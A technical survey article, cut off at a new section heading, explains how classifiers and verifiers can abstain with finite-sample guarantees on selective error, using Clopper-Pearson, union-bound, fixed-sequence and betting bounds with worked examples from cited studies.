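# Calibrated abstention for classifiers and verifiers: finite-sample guarantees on error rates

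## What does it mean to abstain, and which error rate is being bounded?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. A verifier is a program that judges whether a claim, an answer or a piece of reasoning is correct, or whether the evidence supports it. Engineers can let either one abstain, or decline to answer, which the older literature calls rejection. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) gives the example of a physician who judges most breast masses from an ultrasound image but, in subtler cases, refers the patient to a specialist or orders a CT scan. A system that abstains gives fewer answers, but those answers are more reliable if the system is more likely to be wrong on the cases it declines.

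Calibrated abstention is a way to choose when a system should decline to answer, with a proven limit on its error rate. An engineer collects a sample of cases whose right answers are known, uses it to decide when the system should answer, and derives the limit from the size of the sample. The proof assumes only that future cases come from the same source as the sample, so it holds however the model works and whatever the shape of the data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) obtained such a result for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images, counting an answer as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. The 2% is the limit on the error rate among the images the network answers, and the 99.9% is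 the probability that a randomly drawn sample yields a limit that holds.

The idea of abstaining goes back to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. His 1957 paper (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) gave the machine a "rejection channel" for ambiguous signals and derived the design with the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. He returned to the trade-off in 1970. Both papers assumed that the designer knows the probability distributions involved, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Most later work fitted reject options to particular learning methods. In 2005, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Pietraszek showed how to find the best thresholds when the score is proportional to the true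 probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener then gave the subject its present form. They named the "risk-coverage trade-off", plotted error against the share of cases answered, and asked which points on that plot a learner can reach from a finite sample without knowing the distribution.

### Scores, gates and the calibration set

A system that abstains uses a score to tell doubtful cases from easy ones. The score is a number computed for each case without its label. For an image classifier, it is often the largest output of the network's last layer. For a verifier of written reasoning, it may come from the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, or from the model's internal activations. A gate makes the system answer when the score reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers.

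What counts as an error depends on the verifier. A fact-checker that labels claims "supported" or "unsupported" can be wrong with either label. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies verifiers that accept a chain of reasoning if its score is high enough and abstain otherwise, so their only possible error is accepting a chain with a wrong final answer. The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of verifier.

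The word "calibrated" has two meanings here. A calibrated probability matches the facts: among the cases where the system reports 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. A calibrated threshold requires only a score that puts the cases in a useful order. Halving every score turns a reported 70% into 35%, which is false as a probability, but the order stays the same, and half the old threshold selects exactly the same cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point about neural networks, whose outputs look like probabilities but are often poor ones. A coherent ranking is still enough for deciding when to abstain. Calibrated probabilities, on the other hand, can be useless for abstention. If a system is right on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence on every one, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all the cases or none.

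*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on verifying scientific claims, calls the weaker condition rank-calibration. It requires that cases scoring between a lower and a higher threshold have an expected loss at least as great as cases scoring above the higher one. This is strictly weaker than requiring calibrated probabilities, but it is enough to show that raising the threshold never increases the expected loss on accepted answers.

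Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score, so their guarantee holds even for a bad one, but a bad score makes the guarantee less useful. For example, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests a score for whether a question is answerable and finds that right and wrong answers get largely overlapping scores. With that score alone, the upper bounds on the wrong-answer rate were 0.56 and 0.61 for language models of two to three billion parameters, and between 0.31 and 0.47 for models of seven to fourteen billion. A user who will tolerate fewer than 31% wrong answers cannot use this score with any of the models tested. To be useful, a score has to rank answers by the kind of error the user wants to limit, which even a sensible measure of answerability may not do.

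The threshold is chosen using a calibration set of labelled cases that played no part in training. A model may do better on cases it has already seen, so a threshold set on those would be too lenient. The calibration cases must also resemble the ones that follow. The simplest form of this assumption is that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Many results need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new cases would not change their joint distribution. For example, drawing 500 claims at random from an archive of 10,000 without replacement gives draws that are exchangeable but not independent. Each draw changes what remains, but every order of the 500 is equally likely.

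The assumption can fail without anyone noticing. A calibration set collected in spring may not match the claims that arrive in autumn. Cases may also be related to each other. Balaji had two to four chains of reasoning for each mathematics problem, and chains for the same problem are not independent. Counting them all as separate cases would have overstated the amount of evidence, so he used one chain per problem.

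### A thousand cases

Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 claims and would get 200 wrong if it had to give a verdict on all of them. Its gate lets 600 verdicts through, of which 30 are wrong and 570 are right. The 400 withheld verdicts therefore consist of 170 wrong ones and 230 right ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Base error rate | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
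| Joint error | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Selective error | 30 of 600 | 5% |
| Catch rate (share of errors withheld) | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Correct answers lost | 230 of 800 | 28.75% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as having a 3% error rate, having a 5% error rate, or catching 85% of errors. Each claim measures something different, and which one a person needs varies.

The selective error is the fraction of the system's answers that are wrong, here 5%. This is the rate that matters to someone reading a verdict, because she already knows that the system chose to answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which the selective error is the figure to tell a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted.

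An auditor reviewing the whole stream of claims needs to know how many wrong verdicts the gate lets through. This is the joint error, 30 in every 1,000. Traub and colleagues call these wrong verdicts "silent" failures because nothing flags them. They argue that comparisons of scoring methods across all thresholds should average the joint error, because the usual average of selective error gives too much weight to mistakes made at high confidence. When they compared 13 scoring methods on six data sets, changing the measure altered the ranking on five of them. The auditor may also want the catch rate, which is the share of the original errors that the gate removes.

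The operator pays for the 400 claims that now go to human reviewers, so she cares about both coverage and the number of correct answers lost. The system would have got more than half of those claims right.

The rates depend on one another. Joint error is selective error multiplied by coverage, so a selective error of 5% at 60% coverage gives a joint error of 3%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), on monitoring systems in use, bounds selective error by dividing an upper bound on the loss from accepted cases by a lower bound on the acceptance rate. The catch rate is one minus the ratio of joint error to base error, so once the base error is known, the catch rate adds no information beyond the joint error.

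Because selective error is joint error divided by the share of cases accepted, a gate can have a low joint error and still be wrong often on the cases it accepts. Suppose another gate accepts only 100 of the 1,000 claims and gets 30 of them wrong. Its joint error is still 3% and it still catches 85% of errors, but its selective error is 30%, which is worse than that of a system that never abstains. Papers differ on which of the two rates they limit. Gangrade and colleagues limit the joint error, and mention conditioning on acceptance as an alternative that others use. In their toy problem, the input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 with probability x, so labels are hardest to predict near the middle. The best rule with joint error ε answers only near the two ends and covers a share 2√ε of the cases. At a joint error of 1%, it answers 20% of cases, and 5%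 of those answers are wrong.

Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so the joint error falls or stays the same, but the selective error can rise. If the next 100 verdicts removed are all correct, the fact-checker's selective error goes from 5% (30 errors in 600 answers) to 6% (30 in 500). Rank-calibration rules this out for the population as a whole, but real scores are not guaranteed to be rank-calibrated. Balaji notes that conformal risk control, a method for losses that move in one direction as the threshold moves, therefore does not apply directly to selective error.

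How strict a target is depends on the base error rate. The fact-checker meets a target of 20% by answering every claim, so that target doesn't require it to abstain. Balaji calls a target non-vacuous only if it is below the base error rate, and warns that even such a target can be loose. The weakest model in his study solves a third of its problems, so a target of three quarters of its base error rate still allows half of the accepted answers to be wrong.

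A lower error rate at equal coverage does not prove that a gate is better, because the underlying model may be more accurate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares gates placed on an unchanged language model with models trained to abstain. It tracks whether each answer was correct or incorrect before gating or training, and whether it was correct, incorrect or withheld afterward. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a good gate matched the trained model at telling right answers from wrong ones when both systems answered 72.7% of the questions. The trained model still had the lower selective error because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

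Another limitation of selective error is that it averages over everything the system accepts. Suppose 500 of the 600 accepted claims concern everyday matters, with 10 errors, and 100 concern medicine, with 20. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the rate for medical claims is 20%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that this happens in practice. When they changed the mix of groups between calibration and testing, a single overall threshold broke the per-group error limit in up to 47% of trials.

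### Errors in a batch

Some systems process cases in batches. For example, a system might receive a thousand draft answers overnight and pick those that can go to customers without review. The natural error rate here is the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those picked, averaged over batches. The share counts as zero when the system picks none. If the thousand claims above are a typical batch, the false discovery rate is about 5%, the same as the selective error.

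The false discovery rate and the selective error differ when some batches contain no accepted cases. Suppose a system sends 600 answers on half of all nights, 30 of them wrong, and sends none on the other half. The selective error is 5%, the share of all delivered answers that are wrong, but the false discovery rate is 2.5%, the average of 5% and zero. For a fixed threshold and independent cases, the false discovery rate equals the selective error times the probability that a batch contains at least one accepted case. With large batches and reasonable coverage, that probability is close to one, so the two rates are nearly equal. With small batches or a very strict threshold, the false discovery rate can be much lower than the selective error.

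The false discovery rate is an average over batches, so even when it is 5%, 15% of the answers sent in a particular batch can be wrong.

### On average, or with high probability?

So far we have taken the threshold as given. But it is chosen using a calibration set, and a different sample would have produced a different threshold with a different true error rate. Some samples happen to contain few of the system's characteristic mistakes, so the threshold chosen from them is too lax. A guarantee has to account for these unlucky samples, and there are two common ways to do this.

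The target α is the highest error rate the user will accept, and R is the true selective error of whatever gate the calibration set produces. Under a guarantee on average, the expected value of R over all possible calibration sets is at most α. Under a high-probability guarantee, R is at most α with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the permitted chance of drawing a calibration set for which R exceeds α.

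A guarantee on the average error does not imply a high-probability guarantee, or the reverse. Suppose 100 teams each use their own calibration set to keep selective error at or below α = 5%. If the true error is 4% for 90 teams and 14% for the other 10, the average is exactly 5%, so the average guarantee holds. A high-probability guarantee that lets at most a fraction δ = 5% of teams exceed the limit fails, because 10% of them do. If the true error is instead 5% for 90 teams and 30% for the other 10, a high-probability guarantee with δ = 10% holds, but the average is 7.5%. The high-probability guarantee does, however, keep the average below α + δ.

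The choice between a high-probability guarantee and an average one depends on how many calibrations the user relies on. A team that calibrates once and then runs the system for a year will want the high-probability guarantee, because low error rates from other teams' calibrations don't offset a high one from its own. Someone who recalibrates every week, or who oversees many separate systems, may reasonably accept the average guarantee, particularly if it allows higher coverage.

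δ is the probability of drawing a calibration set that leaves the system with an error rate above the target, though people often misread it as the chance that a given answer is wrong. After such a draw, the higher error rate applies to every answer the system gives, and nothing in its behaviour reveals the problem. The 99.9% in the ImageNet result is 1 − δ, since Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.001. They used the same value for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, where their network had a base error rate of about 6.5%. With a target of 2%, the gate answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.49% of those wrong.

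A system may have to meet more than one limit at once. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* sets two limits and gives each half of δ, so that both hold together with probability 90%. It chooses its two thresholds on one set of labelled cases, freezes them, and computes the bounds on another set, because thresholds chosen for their performance on a sample will look better on that sample than they are.

Methods with the same name can carry different guarantees, so one has to read the theorem to know which applies. "Conformal risk control" usually refers to a bound that holds on average, but Salem and colleagues use the name for a procedure whose bound holds with high probability. Their procedure is built on the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact upper limit for an unknown proportion.

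### The system that never answers

A fact-checker that abstains on all 1,000 claims has a joint error of zero, a catch rate of 100%, and a false discovery rate of zero by definition. Its selective error is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but Balaji follows the usual convention and sets it to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that zero risk is trivial to achieve in this way. This useless system therefore satisfies every upper limit on error that this section has defined, both on average and with high probability. Its coverage is zero and it loses all 800 correct answers, so readers can learn very little from an error bound reported without coverage.

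The same loophole exists in calibration. When the calibration set contains too little evidence to support any threshold, a careful procedure issues no certificate, meaning no threshold with a proven bound, and the system abstains on everything. This counts as a success under the guarantee, so failures can only happen when the procedure does issue a certificate. Balaji shows that if it does so with probability p, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ divided by p. With δ at 10% and a certificate issued in one calibration draw out of five, up to half of the issued certificates could be wrong. If certificates are issued in one draw out of ten or fewer, all of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

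This is a worst case, but Balaji produced something close to it in a simulation where he knew the true error rates. In one setting, with a middling score and a target of half the base error, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.5% of 20,000 draws, and 52% of those certificates were wrong. Over all draws, the failure rate was about 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. In settings like this one, the true error rate under a typical wrong certificate exceeded the target by only 4 to 12% of the target's value, so with a 5% limit it would have been at most 5.6%. But an operator acts only on the certificates she gets, so the relevant failure rate for her was about one half.

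For this reason, coverage averaged over calibration sets is not quite enough either. For one of Balaji's models, with a score based on word probabilities and a target equal to the base error rate, the procedure returned nothing in three draws out of four and accepted about four fifths of the cases in the remaining draw. Its average coverage was 20%, the same as that of a system that answers one case in five on every draw.

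## How can a labelled sample certify the error rate among accepted answers?

Suppose the thousand claims from the earlier example are a calibration set, so an engineer knows the right verdict for each. At her threshold the fact-checker answers 600 of them and gets 30 wrong. The observed selective error is 5%, but a certificate must bound the true selective error, which is the error rate over all claims from the same source that the fact-checker would answer.

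### One threshold, fixed in advance

The easiest case is a threshold that the engineer fixed before looking at any calibration labels. The number of claims that pass it, m, varies from sample to sample. Given m, the passing claims are independent draws from the population of claims the system would answer, and each is wrong with probability R, the true selective error. The number of errors among them therefore follows a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R.

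In 1934 Clopper and Pearson showed how to turn a binomial count into a limit on the unknown rate. For e errors in a sample of m, the upper limit is the largest error rate at which e or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. At any higher rate, that probability would be below δ, so the limit falls below the true rate in at most a fraction δ of samples. Statistical software computes the limit as the 1−δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters e+1 and m−e. Geifman and El-Yaniv build on the same limit and note that no tighter numerical bound is possible in this setting.

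If there are no errors, the formula is short. The probability of no errors in m cases at rate b is (1−b)^m, which equals δ when b = 1−δ^(1/m). With δ = 10%, 45 error-free cases give a limit of 4.99% and 44 give 5.10%, so a 5% target needs at least 45 accepted cases. (A later section covers these minimum counts.)

The limit rises quickly with the number of errors. Two errors in 100 accepted cases give a limit of 5.2%, which misses a 5% target even though the observed rate is only 2%. The engineer's 30 errors in 600 give a limit of 6.3%. To certify 5% with 600 accepted claims, she could have had at most 22 errors, an observed rate of 3.7%. The 400 claims on which the system abstained don't help her, because they carry no information about the error rate among the claims it answers.

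### What goes wrong when the engineer searches

In practice the engineer does not have a threshold in advance and wants the lowest one that meets her target. The guarantee no longer holds if she computes the limit at many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes.

To see why, suppose her score is worthless, so that accepted claims are wrong at the same rate, slightly above 5%, at every threshold. Any 5% certificate is then false. If she tests only the 45 highest-scoring claims, she issues a certificate when all 45 happen to be right, which has a probability of 9.9%, within the permitted 10%. If she also tests the top 77, where the limit allows one error, the probability that at least one of the two tests passes is 14.5%. Adding the top 105, with two errors allowed, raises it to 17.6%. Each limit alone is still correct 90% of the time, but searching selects the thresholds where the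 sample happened to contain few errors.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched in this way in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*. Their verifier uses a vision–language model, which takes both images and text, to check claims that one object in a picture is to the left or right of another. They computed a Clopper–Pearson limit at every distinct calibration score, with δ = 10%, and chose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose limit was at most 10%. Because these limits hold only for one threshold at a time, they state that the procedure has no overall guarantee and instead report its performance on held-out claims.

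In eight combinations of model and data set, the average recorded error was between 3.7% and 6.5%. But only 76.3% to 85.7% of the test splits met the 10% target, even though Xiong and colleagues counted a split as a success when the system abstained on everything. A procedure with a proven guarantee would keep the true error within the target for at least 90% of calibration sets. The shortfall is only a rough measure of the damage from searching, because the gates accepted few claims (1.9% in one setting) and the error rate on a handful of test claims can exceed 10% when the true rate does not. Still, the results give no reason to treat the 10% target as guaranteed with 90% confidence. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) makes the general point that a rule without a certificate violates no theorem when it fails, and that the harm comes from users who treat its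 target as a guarantee.

### Paying for the search

One remedy, also used in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, is to choose the threshold on separate data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a judge that translates mathematical answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One version fixes the threshold on a development set and tests it once on the calibration set, so that test can use all of δ. The guarantee depends on keeping the two sets strictly apart, and the development labels cannot count towards the certificate. The guarantee also applies only to the complete frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to searching for a proof, so replacing any part means calibrating again.

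Another remedy is the union bound, or Bonferroni correction. The engineer fixes K candidate thresholds and computes each limit with δ/K in place of δ. Each limit then fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. She may then choose any threshold that passes. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, uses this correction and takes the lowest threshold that passes.

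The union bound widens the margin. With 20 thresholds and δ = 10%, each limit has to hold with probability 99.5%. The limit for 30 errors in 600 accepted cases rises from 6.3% to 7.8%, and certifying a 5% error rate from a sample with no errors takes 104 accepted cases instead of 45. Much of this increase is unnecessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases and their limits tend to fail together. The union bound adds up the probabilities as if the failures never overlapped.

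Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the price by testing fewer thresholds. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, sorts the n calibration cases by score and runs a binary search:

1. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case, and compute the binomial limit for the cases at or above it.
2. If the limit is below the target, move halfway towards the lower scores, so that the gate accepts more. Otherwise move halfway towards the higher scores.
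3. Repeat until the number of steps reaches log₂ n, rounded up, and return the last gate together with its limit.

With 5,000 calibration cases there are 13 steps, so each limit uses δ/13. A union bound over all 5,000 possible thresholds would use δ/5,000. The guarantee applies to the returned limit, which can be well above the target if the score ranks cases badly, so the user has to compare the two.

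The proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It applies the binomial limit at each step as if the threshold had been fixed beforehand, but from the second step on, the choice of threshold depends on the errors found earlier. A thirteen-step search can reach thousands of different thresholds, and dividing δ among all of them would close the gap. For 5,000 cases and δ = 0.001, this would widen the margin above the observed error by about a third.

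### Thresholds taken from the calibration scores

Using a calibration score as the threshold creates a further difficulty. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold at the 46th-highest score. The 45 cases above it behave like independent draws from all cases that score above that value. The 46th case does not, because its score is the threshold itself. If cases at exactly that score are easier than those above it, counting the 46th case adds one that is unusually likely to be right, which makes the limit slightly too low.

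Balaji handles this by leaving the boundary case out. His rule fixes at most 20 set sizes in advance. For a size k, it takes the k-th highest calibration score as the threshold, counts errors only among the k−1 cases strictly above it, and accepts a new case only if its score is strictly higher. He then proves that the rule is valid in three steps:

1. Hold the k-th highest score fixed at some value t. The k−1 cases above it are then independent draws from the population scoring above t, so their errors are binomial with the true selective error at t.
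2. The Clopper–Pearson limit therefore fails with probability at most δ/20. Since this is true for every t, it is also true when t is random.
3. A union bound over the 20 sizes brings the total to δ.

The proof requires independent cases and continuous scores, so that ties have probability zero. Many implementations count the boundary case anyway. Balaji shows that this is safe if cases at the threshold are wrong at least as often as the cases above it. A sensible score should ensure this, but no theorem guarantees it. In his experiments, the choice changed average coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points.

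Selection with Guaranteed Risk produced the CIFAR-10 result given earlier, in which the gate met a 2% target while answering about 85% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv split the 10,000 validation images in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, with δ = 0.001. For a 1% target, the gate answered 78.6% of the test images with an error of 0.92%, and for a 5% target it answered 96.0% with an error of 4.86%. The test error stayed below the reported limit for all six targets they tried.

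However, the reported limits look too low. For the 2% target, the gate accepted 4,241 calibration images (84.82%), with 68 errors (1.60%). The binomial formula with δ/13 gives a limit of about 2.5% for those counts, but the paper reports 1.99%. This doesn't affect the low test error, but the calibration counts don't support the claim that the 2% limit held with probability 99.9%.

### Testing thresholds in order

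For some error rates, searching over many settings requires no statistical correction. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, studied systems that return a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses for one scan. The risk of missing the true label never rises as the sets grow. Their rule picks the smallest sets for which the upper limit on the risk is below the target, both at that size and at every larger size. The rule can choose sets that are too small only if the limit is wrong at one particular size, the one where the true risk crosses the target. The probability of that is at most δ, however many sizes are tested.

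Joint error also moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, so an engineer can scan any number of thresholds to limit it. The calculation uses all 1,000 calibration claims, and 30 accepted errors give an upper limit of 3.8% on the joint error. Selective error can move either way, as shown earlier, so *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats selective classification as a separate problem. The argument about a single crossing point fails if the error rate can cross the target several times.

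*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true selective error is above the target α. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the error rate were exactly α. For 22 errors in 600 and a 5% target, the p-value is about 0.08, so the threshold passes at δ = 10%. For 23 errors it is about 0.11, and the threshold fails. This is the Clopper–Pearson test in another form, which lets us use the many existing methods for testing several hypotheses while keeping the probability of even one false rejection below δ.

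The union bound is one of these methods, and fixed-sequence testing is another. The engineer chooses an order for the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, usually from strict to lenient. She tests each one at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and may use any threshold that passed before it. She doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds, because she can certify one whose true error is above the target only if the first such threshold in her order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds whether the error rate rises or falls after that threshold.

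Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, a 15% target and 1,001 thresholds, leaving out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. A union bound would have tested each threshold at about δ/1,000. Across several kinds of task, fixed-sequence testing passed many more settings than the union bound did. They also tested uniform bounds, which hold at every threshold simultaneously even though the engineer needs only one good threshold, and found them quite poor in practice.

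A weakness of fixed-sequence testing is that it stops at the first failure. The strictest thresholds accept too few cases for any test to pass, however good the system is. Balaji calculates that with δ = 10% and nine usable cases in the first test, the sequence can't certify a target error rate below 23%, even if all nine answers are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version that starts at several points in the order and divides δ equally among them. This helps when nobody knows in advance where the good thresholds are.

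Balaji instead changes where the sequence starts. He takes the thresholds from the scores of the training problems, at levels that would accept 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of them. He does not take them from the calibration scores, because the first bad threshold would then depend on the calibration sample. He skips every level that is expected to accept too few calibration cases to pass. If he started at the minimum number of cases, a single error among them would end the sequence, so he uses a multiple of the minimum (between 1 and 4) that he chooses by simulation before calibrating.

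He compared this procedure with his union-bound rule on 21 combinations of language model and score, each with 67 to 158 calibration problems, and it had higher average coverage in all 21. When the target error rate was three quarters of the base rate, the procedure raised average coverage across the combinations from 5% to 16%, and the share of calibration draws that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%.

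Balaji also tried a procedure that starts at the first set size that passes and continues from there at full δ. With the target equal to the base error rate, its average coverage was 43%, compared with 21% for the union-bound rule and 39% for the proven sequence. The one-event argument doesn't apply because the starting point depends on the data, and he has no proof for the procedure. Its failure rate stayed below 8% in eight simulated settings, within the permitted 10%, but a user can't know whether her own case is similar to those settings.

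### Which bound to use

Each of these methods needs an upper limit on the error rate at a single threshold. The Clopper–Pearson limit is one option, but many papers use more general bounds that also work when an error can be partial. For example, a system that extracts names from a document may find three of four, which counts as an error of 0.25.

The table gives the main formulas, where r is the average loss over m accepted cases and s is the standard deviation of the loss. The last two columns apply them to yes-or-no errors, with δ = 10%.

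| Bound | Upper limit | Limit for 30 errors in 600 | Error-free cases needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | largest b for which e or fewer errors have probability at least δ | 6.3% | 45 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | smaller of a sharper Hoeffding limit and a binomial limit computed at δ/2.718 | 6.9% | 45 |
| Empirical Bernstein | r + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(m−1)) | 8.3% | 141 |
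| Hoeffding | r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) | 9.4% | 461 |
| Betting | smallest rate against which a betting strategy has multiplied its stake by more than 1/δ | depends on the strategy | depends on the strategy |

Hoeffding's bound uses only the average loss and the number of cases. It allows for the greatest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, so it is far too loose when errors are rare. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance measured in the sample, so its main term is small when the losses are nearly all alike. It also has an extra term, the last in the formula, that shrinks only as the number of cases grows. With few cases, this term can make the bound looser than Hoeffding's.

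Betting bounds use an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, one case at a time, that the average loss is below α. After a case with loss x, her wealth is multiplied by 1 + κ(α − x), where κ is the size of her bet, chosen before she sees the case. If the true average loss is α or more, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. With δ = 10%, turning one dollar into ten therefore certifies the threshold. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases that correspond to particular betting strategies. A better strategy can adapt to the data, and *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives an example in which betting intervals exploit both a small variance and a lopsided distribution.

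Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on a million simulated samples per setting. For losses that could take any value between 0 and 1, the betting bound was the tightest. For yes-or-no losses, it did about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus, but they recommend the exact binomial bound, which is tighter than both. They also warn against the usual normal approximation, whose bounds were too low too often when errors were rare and samples were small. With no errors in the sample, the approximation gives a bound of zero.

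In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) compared three bounds using real outputs from six language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were extracting names, extracting fields into a structured format, answering questions, and choosing among fixed answers. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a data set, a score and a target of at most 20%. Kotte tested thresholds from strict to lenient, stopped at the first failure, and counted the configurations in which at least one threshold passed.

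| | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 716 configurations | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| 88 with low variance | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| 628 with high variance | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Share certified with a tenth of the data for calibration | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The betting bound certified every configuration that the Bernstein bound did, and the Bernstein bound certified every configuration that the Hoeffding bound did. Nearly all of the gain came from low-variance configurations. In the main run, no certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test data. But even the best bound certified only 11% of configurations, largely because the models' base error rates were far above the targets. When the base error rate is that high, every valid method has to abstain on a minimum share of cases, which a later section derives.

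With looser targets, the two simpler bounds, Hoeffding and Bernstein, switched order. At a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At 40%, they certified 57, 55 and 48. Kotte attributes the reversal to an extra term in Bernstein's bound. Looser targets let in tasks with more errors and hence more variance, and on those tasks the measured variance is too close to its maximum to offset the extra term. For yes-or-no errors, he shows that Hoeffding can outperform Bernstein only when the target is above roughly 17%, and the threshold is higher for most sample sizes.

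Kotte's choice of starting threshold also affects these counts. His sequence begins at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 cases, but none of his three tests can pass on 20 cases at a target of 20% or less, even if every answer is correct. A configuration could therefore be certified at these targets only if its first threshold accepted more than 20 cases. Balaji solved this problem by moving the starting point, and a better starting point might have changed Kotte's totals for all three bounds.

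The exact binomial limit was not among the three, although it applies to the question-answering and fixed-choice tasks. Balaji tested it on verifiers whose errors are all yes-or-no, and got the opposite ranking for betting. With the same thresholds and the same division of δ, average coverage was 21.1% with the exact limit, 15.6% with Hoeffding–Bentkus and 8.7% with a betting bound. Neither alternative beat the exact limit in any of the 21 combinations. A theoretical reason is that, for a fixed number of accepted cases, no other non-randomised test of the same size is better at detecting a low error rate.

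The two studies are compatible. Betting-based bounds suit partial losses, where the binomial formula doesn't apply. When every answer is either right or wrong, the exact binomial limit is the best choice, and an engineer who wants more coverage should look for a way to search thresholds that needs a smaller correction for multiple testing.

### COIN and question answering

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies these limits to language models that answer questions. It scores each calibration question by the model's uncertainty and counts the errors among questions below a candidate uncertainty level. From that count, it computes an upper limit on the true error rate, using either Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding. It then selects the highest uncertainty level whose limit is within the target. The paper describes this as control of the false discovery rate, but it bounds the selective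 error, with δ = 5%.

The final stage has the weakness described above. Wang and colleagues argue that they need no correction for testing many levels because the true error rate typically rises with uncertainty, but a typical pattern is not enough for a proof. Their formula requires every stricter level to pass, which would make the method a fixed sequence. Read literally, however, it could never select anything, because the strictest level accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper limit on the error rate is 95%. They describe the procedure only as taking the largest level that passes. That search has the promised guarantee if the true error rate rises steadily with uncertainty, but otherwise it has no proof.

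In the experiments the error rates came out as intended, at least on average. The researchers used five language models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and on TriviaQA, and averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average errors were:

| Data set | Share used for calibration | Target 15% | Target 19% | Target 23% |
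|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50% | 14.2% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| TriviaQA | 50% | 12.6% | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 10.2% | 15.2% | 17.0% |

With less calibration data, the limits are wider, so the method answers fewer questions and the error falls further below the target. On CommonsenseQA, the error levels off at 16.5%, below the targets of 19% and 23%, because the system is already answering every question. These figures are averages, so they can't show whether the error stayed within the target in 95% of splits, as guaranteed. The TriviaQA figures also depend on the definition of a correct answer. By default, Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.7 on an automatic measure.

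On CommonsenseQA with a 15% target, the system kept 85% of the Qwen model's correct answers. Conformal alignment, a batch method of the kind covered in a later section, kept 49%. It bounds an average over batches, so the two systems offer different guarantees.

With a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model and a 25% error target, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of the correct answers and the Clopper–Pearson version only 79%, even though Hoeffding's limit is never below Clopper–Pearson's and so can't let more answers through on the same data. The scoring probably explains this. Wang and colleagues recorded zero for any split in which the test error exceeded the target. The Clopper–Pearson limit lets the error come closer to the target, so random variation in the test set pushes more splits over it.

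## What do conformal methods guarantee when a system may decline?

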